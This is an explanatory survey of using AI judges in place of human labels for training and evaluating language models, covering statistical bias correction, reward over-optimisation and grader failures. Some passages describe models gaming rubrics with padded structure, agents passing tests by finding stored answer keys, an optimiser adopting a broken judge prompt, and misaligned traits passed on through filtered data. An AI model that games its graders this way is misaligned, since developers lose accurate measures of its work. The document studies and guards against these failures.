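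The gains came in cases where GPT-4o's labels were inconsistent with one another. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake throughout, the reward model learns the mistake and agrees with the label, so the pair is not flagged for human review. The main safeguard is a human check of a small number of pairs, under 0.1% of the data, on which the reward model and the label agree strongly.

The accuracy figures are also suspiciously high. In Google's study, reward models trained entirely on human labels predicted people's choices on Anthropic's data only 72% to 76% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 63% agreement rate among annotators for the helpfulness part of that data. The labels that counted as human in the *RLTHF* test were probably much more consistent than ordinary crowd labels, so developers may save less human work in practice than the test suggests.

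*Skywork-Reward-V2* divided the work differently. For each pair it judged, the LLM was given similar human-labelled pairs as examples, so one human label can guide many AI labels.

### Safety, honesty and expert work

The studies so far have mostly measured helpfulness and the quality of summaries. On safety, Google's raters judged 88% of responses harmless from the model trained on AI labels, against 76% from the model trained on human labels. But a harmlessness rate doesn't penalise unnecessary refusals, so a model that refused every request would score close to 100%.

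Human labels seem to matter more for privacy, where the right answer depends on what people expect. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 scenarios, such as one where an AI agent with access to the user's private files writes an email. For each pair of responses, people marked what the agent had leaked or left out, chose the better one and explained why.

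The researchers then trained small models by reinforcement learning, with a frozen copy of each model as its judge. Without human annotations, the judge's choices were close to chance, and training made the models worse. When the same judge was given people's comments on two other responses to the same prompt, training improved the models. For Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, the share of responses that neither leaked private information nor left out anything important rose from 19.1% to 32.6%. A reward model trained on the human labels raised it to 26.1%, and a rule that searched for forbidden words raised it to 21.9%.

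This comparison of human and AI labels is imperfect because the unaided judges had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a frontier judge might have done better without help. But the annotations helped frontier judges too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.5's agreement with the researchers' labels for leaks rose from 0.59 to 0.67 when it was given people's annotations of the other response, although this test covered only 30 scenarios. The LLM judges that scored the trained models were also given human annotations, which may have biased them towards models trained on the same kind of annotations.

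There is even less evidence on honesty. Anthropic's annotators chose the more informative and honest answer, so Google's helpfulness results mix the two qualities. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, when the model trained on AI labels did not. But when people ranked 70 examples without knowing which model wrote them, the difference in accuracy was not significant. Neither Google's study nor the one by Banerjee and colleagues measured how often a model admits that it doesn't know something.

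For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the judgements of carefully trained experts as the gold standard, though they didn't test this. Experts can disagree even after training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes aligning their standards before rating 360 AI responses on mental health, and still disagreed. The researchers attribute this to different professional frameworks rather than misunderstood instructions. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), mental-health experts rated two types of AI-generated therapy feedback highly but couldn't reliably agree on which was better.

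If experts choose almost at random between two good answers, their labels may add little to AI ones. If they follow different schools of thought, a developer that merges their labels has to decide which school its model will follow. None of these studies compared a model trained on expert labels with one trained on AI labels, so it isn't known how much expert labels would improve a model in these fields.

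## How many human labels does it take to correct a biased AI judge?

Banerjee and colleagues checked their LLM judge on 50 comparisons per task, which gave them enough human labels to notice a gross error but too few to measure a small one. A developer that wants to measure and remove a judge's bias usually has a few ground-truth human labels and as many judge scores as it is willing to pay for. Extra judge scores don't help it find the bias, because they all contain it, but the developer can calculate how many human labels it needs.

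### Subtracting the judge's errors

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a new model's answers people would accept. An LLM judge accepts 89% of 100,000 answers. People then check another 500, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge scores those too.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 396 | 4 | 400 |
| People reject | 54 | 46 | 100 |
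| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

On these 500 answers, the judge accepts 90% and people accept 80%, so the judge seems to overstate the acceptance rate by 10 points. Subtracting 10 points from 89% gives a corrected estimate of 79%.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, apply it to LLM judges and credit the framework to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The estimator is

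$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde s_j\right)$$

Here *s* is 1 if a person accepts an answer and 0 otherwise, and *s̃* is the judge's verdict on the same scale. The first sum is the judge's average over the *N* answers that nobody checked, 0.89 in the example. The second is the average gap between people and the judge on the *n* answers that both scored, which is −0.10. Because people checked a random sample, the judge's bias is the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out.

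However, 500 answers give only an estimate of the bias. The variance of the corrected figure, which is its expected squared error, is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(s-\tilde s)}{n}$$

With 100,000 judge scores, the part divided by *N* is tiny. In the other part, Var(*s* − *s̃*) is 0.106, while the human labels alone have a variance of 0.160, so the judge helps. But if its verdicts had little to do with people's, the difference would vary more than the human labels do by themselves, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge. A weight λ solves this problem:

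$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar s_n + \lambda\left(\bar{\tilde s}_N - \bar{\tilde s}_n\right)$$

The bars denote averages over the checked (*n*) or unchecked (*N*) answers. This version starts from the human average of 80% and adjusts it for chance differences between the checked and unchecked answers. The judge accepted 90% of the checked answers and 89% of the others, which suggests that the checked answers were slightly better than usual. A weight of 0 leaves the human average unchanged, and a weight of 1 gives the original estimator.

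With unlimited judge scores, the variance is [Var(*s*) − 2λ Cov(*s*, *s̃*) + λ² Var(*s̃*)]/*n*. It is smallest when λ is Cov(*s*, *s̃*)/Var(*s̃*), which is 0.8 in the example and gives an estimate of 79.2%. Substituting that weight leaves

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2), \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. The effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. In the example ρ is 0.6, so 500 labels are worth 500/0.64, or about 781. If ρ were 0.9, they would be worth about 2,630. The 95% margin of error would fall from ±3.5 percentage points with people alone to ±2.8 or ±1.5. With 10,000 judge scores instead of an unlimited number, the 2,630 would drop to about 2,190. Dorner and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no verdicts,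 no other unbiased method can get more out of the same labels and scores unless it models individual prompts.

A correlation of 0.9 is hard to reach. The judge in the example agrees with people on 442 of the 500 answers, or 88%, but its correlation is only 0.6. If people and the judge each accepted 80% of answers, they would have to agree on about 97% of them for a correlation of 0.9.

### Why a weaker judge can at most halve the labels

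Developers most need help with evaluation when a model is new and possibly better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's verdict is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The effective sample size is then at most 2*n*, however many scores the judge provides.

The reason is that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it evaluates. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right. The judge catches all 50 failures but also rejects 50 good answers, so it is right 95% of the time, just like the model. Unlimited judge scores would establish that it rejects 10% of answers. But half of those rejected answers are good, and only human labels can show this. By the formula, the judge's scores make each human label worth 1.9 labels here, close to the limit.

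The theorem assumes yes-or-no scores, a random sample of human labels and an unbiased estimate. It also compares two rates that mean much the same thing only if judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. A similar limit has been proved for prediction-powered inference when judges give probabilities instead of verdicts, but not for every unbiased method. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each also rarely saved more than half the labels.

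In practice the savings were often much smaller. Dorner and colleagues first used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using one model's answers as the answer key for another. The factor stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model, and was below two even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of a single answer, the factor rose in every case but exceeded two only for weaker models. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared answers from six chatbots and GPT-4 was the judge, the factor came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. Earlier applications of the method to model evaluation had rarely gained more than 50%.

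### High agreement, wrong ranking

A developer that only needs to know which of two models is better may still need to correct the judge, because its bias often depends on the model. A bias that affects both models equally leaves their order unchanged. But suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and uses its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct. It therefore gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85, though their true scores are 85 and 95.

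Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the models are right on every question the judge gets right, and report that real classifiers come fairly close to this pattern. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, judged the ten best models on that test, it ranked them badly out of order.

Agreement that looks high doesn't rule this out. If a judge agrees with people on a share *r* of answers, its bias can be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction. Without further assumptions, only models more than 2(1 − *r*) apart are sure to be ranked correctly. At 90% agreement, that is 20 points. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so being sure of their order would require over 99% agreement for every model.

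Agreement can be high even when the judge's verdicts are random. If people accept 95% of a model's answers and a judge accepts a random 95%, the two agree 90.5% of the time. The judge's acceptance rate is exactly right, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with people's, so they don't reduce the number of human labels needed. A developer that reports a judge's agreement should therefore also report its correlation with the human labels, separately for each model.

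### Is judging easier than answering?

Checking is often easier than doing, as with the itineraries in DeepSeek's travel task, so the factor-of-two limit may not always hold. Dorner and colleagues accept this exception and calculate its size for prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε no greater than 1, the gain can be up to 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each human label worth up to four, and a twentyfold gain would require a judge that makes at most a tenth as many.

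That requirement gets stricter as models improve. If a model fails on 20% of tasks, a judge that errs on 2% meets it. Once the model fails on only 2%, the judge can err on no more than 0.2%. A program that checks an itinerary may be that reliable if it checks the right conditions, but an LLM judge that reads an essay probably isn't.

The MT-Bench result is some evidence against the objection for open-ended tasks, because GPT-4 only had to compare two answers. LLM judges on that benchmark agreed with experts about 85% of the time. Each comparison has at most one winner, so the average win rate across the six chatbots can't exceed 50%. For a typical chatbot, the judge was right more often than the chatbot won, so the theorem set no limit, yet the factor still stayed below two. GPT-4 is only one judge, though, and is now several generations old, so a current model might well do better.

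Disagreement among people also limits how much a judge can help, however accurate it is. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they labelled independently and were equally likely to prefer either response, the correlation between two contractors was about 0.45. Even a judge that predicted exactly what share of people would prefer each response would then have a ρ² of only 0.45 with one person's label, so each label would be worth about 1.8 labels used without the judge. For questions of taste or values, even a perfect judge may therefore do no more than roughly double the value of each human label.

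### From measuring models to training them

The same correction can be applied during training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build it into direct preference optimization. They compute the training loss on a large set of AI labels. They then take the pairs that people also labelled, calculate how much higher or lower the loss is with the AI labels than with the human ones, and subtract that difference:

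$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\left[\ell(\text{AI label}_j) - \ell(\text{human label}_j)\right]$$

The weights *w* are larger for pairs that the current model would be more likely to write, because people may have labelled responses from a different model. The method assumes that the human labels are accurate, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that both models could plausibly have written the same responses. A second version drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. According to the error bound for the first version, halving how often the AI and human labels differ halves the number of human labels needed for a given accuracy.

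In the main experiments, the researchers reversed 40% of the labels in public datasets to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. On the summarization task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture without correction beat the reference summaries 65% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The win rate was 79% with the correction, compared with 80% when every pair had a correct label.

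These results are weaker evidence about biased judges than the title suggests, because the experiments reversed labels at random, while a real judge's errors follow a pattern. The experiments also didn't include a model trained on the correct 20% alone. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its errors are random, its correlation with evenly split human labels is only 0.2, which by the earlier formula makes each human label worth just 4% more. Training a model is more complicated than estimating an average, but much of the gain may have come from reducing the influence of the bad labels. In a more realistic test with two models as annotators, the correction raised the win rate from 72% to 79%, but the "human" labels came from the larger model.

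Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, start from a weakness in every unbiased correction. Since its accuracy depends on the human labels, adding AI labels stops helping at some point, even if the AI judge is nearly perfect. They therefore let some of the judge's bias through in exchange for less random error. In their method, a number *a* between 0 and 1 sets how much of the bias to remove. With unlimited AI labels, the best value is

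$$a^{*} = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where *B* is the size of the bias that the AI labels introduce into each training step, and *S*/*n* is the lowest variance that an unbiased correction can reach with *n* human labels. A nearly unbiased judge gives an *a* near 0, so the model learns almost entirely from AI labels. A badly biased judge, or a large number of human labels, pushes *a* towards 1. If *B*² equals *S*/*n*, then *a* is 0.5 and the expected squared error is half that of the best unbiased correction. The factor-of-two theorem doesn't apply to this method, because the theorem covers only unbiased estimates.

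The developer doesn't know *B* in advance, so the method estimates what it needs from the human labels as training proceeds. It assumes that those labels are correct and that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution.

| Experiment | Trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Mixed, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues: summaries, win rate | 20% | Not tested | 65% | 79% |
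| Frankel and colleagues: reward model with a real AI judge, accuracy | 5% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Frankel and colleagues: preference tuning with 10% of AI labels reversed, accuracy | 5% | 64% | 67% | 72% |

The preference-tuning experiment used trusted labels for 5% of about 58,000 pairs, or roughly 2,900. Training on trusted labels alone reached only 68% accuracy, even with six times as many. A reward model reached 77% with 1% of the trusted labels, or about 780, plus labels from an AI judge that was wrong 20% of the time. Without the AI labels, it reached 64%. The researchers hid most of the labels in existing datasets instead of collecting new ones, so these counts show how few trusted labels the method needed, regardless of who supplied them.

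Some of the gains probably come from how the method changes training in general, rather than from information the judge provides about people's preferences. Frankel and colleagues tested four actual models as judges. One had a randomly initialised output layer and agreed with the trusted labels 50% of the time, no better than chance, yet using it still raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. A judge with 74% agreement also produced a better reward model than one with 82%.

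### When no number of judge scores reveals the bias

Both training methods use trusted labels to find the bias. It would be cheaper to correct known biases, such as a preference for long answers, from the judge's own comparisons. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this is impossible in the usual statistical model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula with a term for length:

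$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(q_A-q_B)+c\,(x_A-x_B)]}}$$

*q* is an answer's quality, *x* is its length, and *c* is how strongly the judge favours length. Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time, which makes the expression in square brackets equal to 1. The long answer could be better by 1 with no length bias, or the two could be equally good with a length bias worth 1. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the 73% but wouldn't show which explanation is right. This ambiguity remains with any number of answers, because adding *k* times each answer's length to its quality and subtracting *k* from *c* leaves every probability unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold added no information about *c*.

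Software that fits this model still produces a corrected ranking because it has a built-in assumption that quality and length are unrelated. That assumption failed on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. People tended to score longer summaries higher, so correcting for length removed some real quality differences from the ranking, and the share of the best summaries ranked at the top fell from 52% to 43%.

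Correcting the judge for length and formatting raised its agreement with people from 58% to 86% on part of LLMBar, a test designed to make the worse answers more attractive. The correction used the human labels to estimate how much weight length deserved. Only human verdicts could show that the judge's preference for long answers was a bias on LLMBar but partly sound judgement on SummEval.

A few trusted labels are enough to decide cautiously whether to correct a judge. Xu and colleagues propose applying the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, the rule never applied a harmful correction in their tests, although 60 sets of answers are too few to rule out an error rate of up to 6%. The rule also missed many useful corrections, applying only 34% of them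 with ten trusted comparisons and 59% with 40.

Some biases can be measured without human labels. Showing the judge each pair in both orders reveals whether it favours the answer that comes first. Giving it short and long versions of the same content shows how much it rewards length itself, and Xu and colleagues confirmed that this design makes *c* measurable. But it measures only the judge's preference for length. If people also find the longer version clearer, removing the whole effect would again make the ranking worse.

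### A number of labels, not a percentage

Rearranging the variance formula gives the number of human labels needed for a 95% margin of error of ±*h*:

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,\text{Var}(s)\,(1-\rho^2)}{h^2}$$

For a model whose answers people accept 80% of the time, with plenty of judge scores, this comes to:

| Margin of error | People only | Judge with ρ = 0.6 | Judge with ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
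| ±5 points | 246 | 157 | 47 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 437 | 130 |
| ±1 point | 6,147 | 3,934 | 1,168 |

The formula doesn't include the number of judge scores, so a developer needs about 437 labels for the middle case whether the judge scores 10,000 answers or 10 million. The human share would be about 4% in the first case and 0.004% in the second, with the same precision. The training results fit this, since the best setting in *ABC-Align* depends on the number of human labels and the judge's bias. A rule requiring a fixed percentage of human labels would require too few in small projects and far too many in large ones.

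The minimum applies to one model on one kind of task. A judge's bias can change with the model it evaluates, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that it has to be estimated separately for each model. Ten models on five kinds of task, at 437 labels each, would require 21,850 labels. Rare failures also have to be measured more precisely. Measuring a 1% failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 human labels without an AI judge, and a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates could reduce that number by at most half.

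Developers can sometimes reuse old labels, but the saving is uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use human labels to estimate how often the judge is right on each kind of answer: how often it accepts good answers (*q*<sub>1</sub>) and how often it rejects bad ones (*q*<sub>0</sub>). If the judge accepts a share *p* of a model's answers, the corrected share is

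$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

If a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 60% means that half the answers are good. The same correction works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, as long as those two rates don't. In one example with this judge, about 200 human labels bring the 95% interval below 10 points, but the corrected share of good answers there is zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. When half the answers are good, the same variance formula puts the requirement at roughly 640 labels, while people alone could reach that precision with about 380. Correcting the judge therefore saves labels only if the developer can reuse them across several models and the judge makes the same errors on all those models.

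## What goes wrong when no person checks the graders?

Correcting for a grader's errors works only while those errors stay the same, and training tends to change them. Reinforcement learning favours the responses that the grader overrates. A grader that judged 90% of the starting model's answers correctly may judge far fewer correctly a few hundred steps later. The training score won't show this decline, because it comes from the same grader.

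### Scores that rise while quality falls

Researchers call the result over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for human labels by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

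In the simpler of their two methods, the model writes *n* responses and the proxy picks the best. The gain in gold score was then

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d*² measures how far the chosen responses have moved from what the starting model would write. It is the average of the log ratio in InstructGPT's penalty, and here it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 (made-up values). Picking the best of about 150 responses gives the largest gain, 1.0. Picking the best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives only 0.66, although the proxy rates those responses higher. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with log *d* in place of the last *d*.

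Larger proxies and proxies trained on more labels did better, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Penalizing drift from the starting model made runs settle sooner, but at any given distance from that model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

How far, then, can a given number of labels take a model? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as choosing among responses whose true quality varies at random with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

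$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the distance from the starting model (Gao's *d*²), *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, moving further can raise the proxy score but not the ceiling on true quality. More labels raise that ceiling very slowly. If *p* is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises it by only about 39%. The square-root-of-log pattern also fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

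The theorem also assumes that labels follow true quality with at most random noise, which a biased judge's labels don't.

### Gaming a rubric

In 2026, two teams at the data vendor Scale AI found the same rise and fall with rubrics, which might seem harder to exploit than a single opaque score because they spell out what counts as good.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini applying the rubrics. Every 20 steps, they graded answers to separate benchmark questions with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs at least 20 times as much. On the medical benchmark, the largest model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. Responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headers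 and placeholder lists, which met the criteria about structure but contained little information.

Their remedy, rubric dropout, hides a random part of each rubric at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the score when that criterion is hidden, while a better answer scores well on almost any selection of criteria. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same selection, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

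| Benchmark and rubric | Best score in training | Average late in training | Training judge's excess, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medical, about half hidden | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science, about half hidden | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so Yang and colleagues also tried hiding similar criteria together, which helped a little more. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria was worse than hiding none. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

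Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have produced a better model than either dropout run did late in training. But the developer would have to know where the peak was, and the training judge did not show this.

A small human audit could have found the science peak. If people checked 100 criteria at the peak and another 100 at step 600, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, well below the actual fall. The medical score fell by only about 3 points, and a margin that small would require checking roughly 1,800 criteria at each checkpoint. The real number would be higher, because verdicts on the same answer aren't independent.

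Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the grader's mistakes from the rubric's. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. At each checkpoint, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit, and the researchers measured the share that all three rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Typical mistakes were crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied the required claim. A more accurate automated grader therefore removes much of this problem.

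Using a panel of graders doesn't fix a flawed rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, a panel of three models preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% for being correct or leaving something out.

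A person who read the rubrics would have noticed some of this. Both teams trained on RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. Yang and colleagues print the rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. It requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and a numbered list of anatomical factors, even though it also asks for a brief answer. A missing penalty is harder to notice than absurd requirements like these, and a person would find it more reliably by comparing whole answers without the rubric.

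Mahmoud and colleagues also offer an automated warning that needs no second grader. They have the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probability the model assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of when the panel's rubric score peaked. A developer can use this method to decide when to stop training, but because it measures progress towards the rubric, it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

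In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace over-optimisation to rewards that can't distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. An audit of typical responses may miss a grader's failures on the highest-scoring responses, which training reinforces most.

### Checkers that measure the wrong thing

Programs that check answers aren't swayed by formatting, but they can still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 coding tasks drawn from GitHub, and software developers screened every task before the benchmark's release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 are all sound.

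The audit doesn't give an error rate for training environments. OpenAI chose tasks that models failed, so its sample would overrepresent overly strict tests and provide little evidence about tests that accept wrong solutions. Developers may also filter out training tasks that their model never solves, as DeepSeek did. In training, a test that rejects every attempt mainly wastes computing time, while a test that accepts a bad solution reinforces that solution.

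The audit does show that one round of human screening isn't enough, even for tests that people wrote for real software. A second review may work best after capable models have attempted the tasks, because their failures help identify suspect ones. In September 2026, Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, released a second version of its coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and acknowledged that benchmarks built from open-source GitHub issues have real limitations.

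Agents that operate a computer are harder to check because the spreadsheets, 3D drawings and financial memos they produce can be acceptable in many forms. Benchmarks such as OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam rely on programs to decide whether such work is good enough, according to Scale Labs. A program that inspects only the finished work can also miss problems in how the agent produced it. When Scale Labs tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases, up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly prohibited.

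Faults in the surrounding software can be even cruder. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model kept rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced no ratings, and the software silently filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 happened to be close to the human average, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. In another case, agents passed every test by finding stored answer keys, although their true pass rate was 68%.

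Wahi's report covers one engineer's systems, which optimised prompts instead of a model's parameters and had as few as nine test cases in a suite. Still, anyone who had opened a single output from the broken judge would have seen the problem. Automated safeguards help too. Wahi runs agents where they can't reach the answers, lets mechanical checks overrule the judge, and plants "canary" tasks that no agent can pass legitimately, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

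### Preferences that have nothing to do with quality

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish bias from ordinary error. Missing a false claim is an error. A judge is biased if its verdict changes systematically with something irrelevant, such as a confident tone or an invented citation, while the quality of the answers stays the same. Their benchmark covers twelve such biases.

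*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured several biases in five judges from 2024 and 2025, using pairs of responses that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In the formatting test, both responses had the same content, but one used headings and bullet points and the other was in plain prose. In the length test, one response was a padded version of the other. Each score below is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the formatted or longer response, minus the share on which it chose the other.

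| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The order of the responses hardly mattered, although earlier research had found that it did. Judges did not uniformly favour responses from their own model family. The large formatting scores could mean that the formatted responses really were easier to read, so two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs are enough to detect a gap of 40 points, but too few to be sure of a gap of 17.

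Instructions can also bias a judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge four worked examples before it marked answers to questions about videos. When three of the four examples ended in "yes", the judge accepted 86% of answers on one dataset, where people accepted 56.5%, and 83% on another, where people accepted 63.5%. When only one example ended in "yes", its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 percentage points of people's. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards accepting answers, so examples that leaned the same way made it accept too many. They tested only one set of examples with three acceptances, and that set also had a different mix of questions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

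Judge biases are probably the easiest of these failures to catch. Ahmad and colleagues needed 200 human-checked answers per dataset to detect the inflation, and balancing the examples adds no expense. Controlled pairs like Soumik's need no human labels. Soumik had judges reason through a rubric and judge each pair in both orders, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 points. The best combination of judge and method agreed with people only 71% of the time.

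These automated tests only cover biases that someone has thought of, while training searches much more widely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a way to study that search by planting known biases in a judge and tracking how a model learns to exploit them.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

A developer that distrusts one judge can add another, but the benefit depends on whether the two fail on the same answers. If each judge wrongly accepts a share *e* of bad answers, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then both accept a bad answer with probability

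$$e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

If each judge misses 10% of bad answers (*e* = 10%) and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad answers get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second judge catches only 45% of the bad answers the first one missed, instead of 90%.

Real models' errors seem to be substantially correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern in their graders. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in about seven times as many cases as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type of mistake were nearly identical.

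This also limits what their panel can detect. An undeserved credit counted as a mistake only if all three frontier models rejected it, so any error that even one of them shared with the grader went uncounted. Using judges from different companies helps, but as with *RLTHF*, a person has to check answers on which the models agree to find a mistake they all share. A developer trying to save money would be most inclined to skip those answers.

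### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Model-written data can pass on traits that aren't visible in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano in its prompt that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on the rest. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

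Models passed on harmful traits in the same way. The researchers took number lists from a model they had fine-tuned to misbehave and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student model trained on those lists gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with under 1% for students trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same model or very similar ones. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the trait to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain this. If the teacher is a small training step away from the shared starting point, a small step of imitating its outputs on any subject can't move the student away from the teacher, and will generally move it closer.

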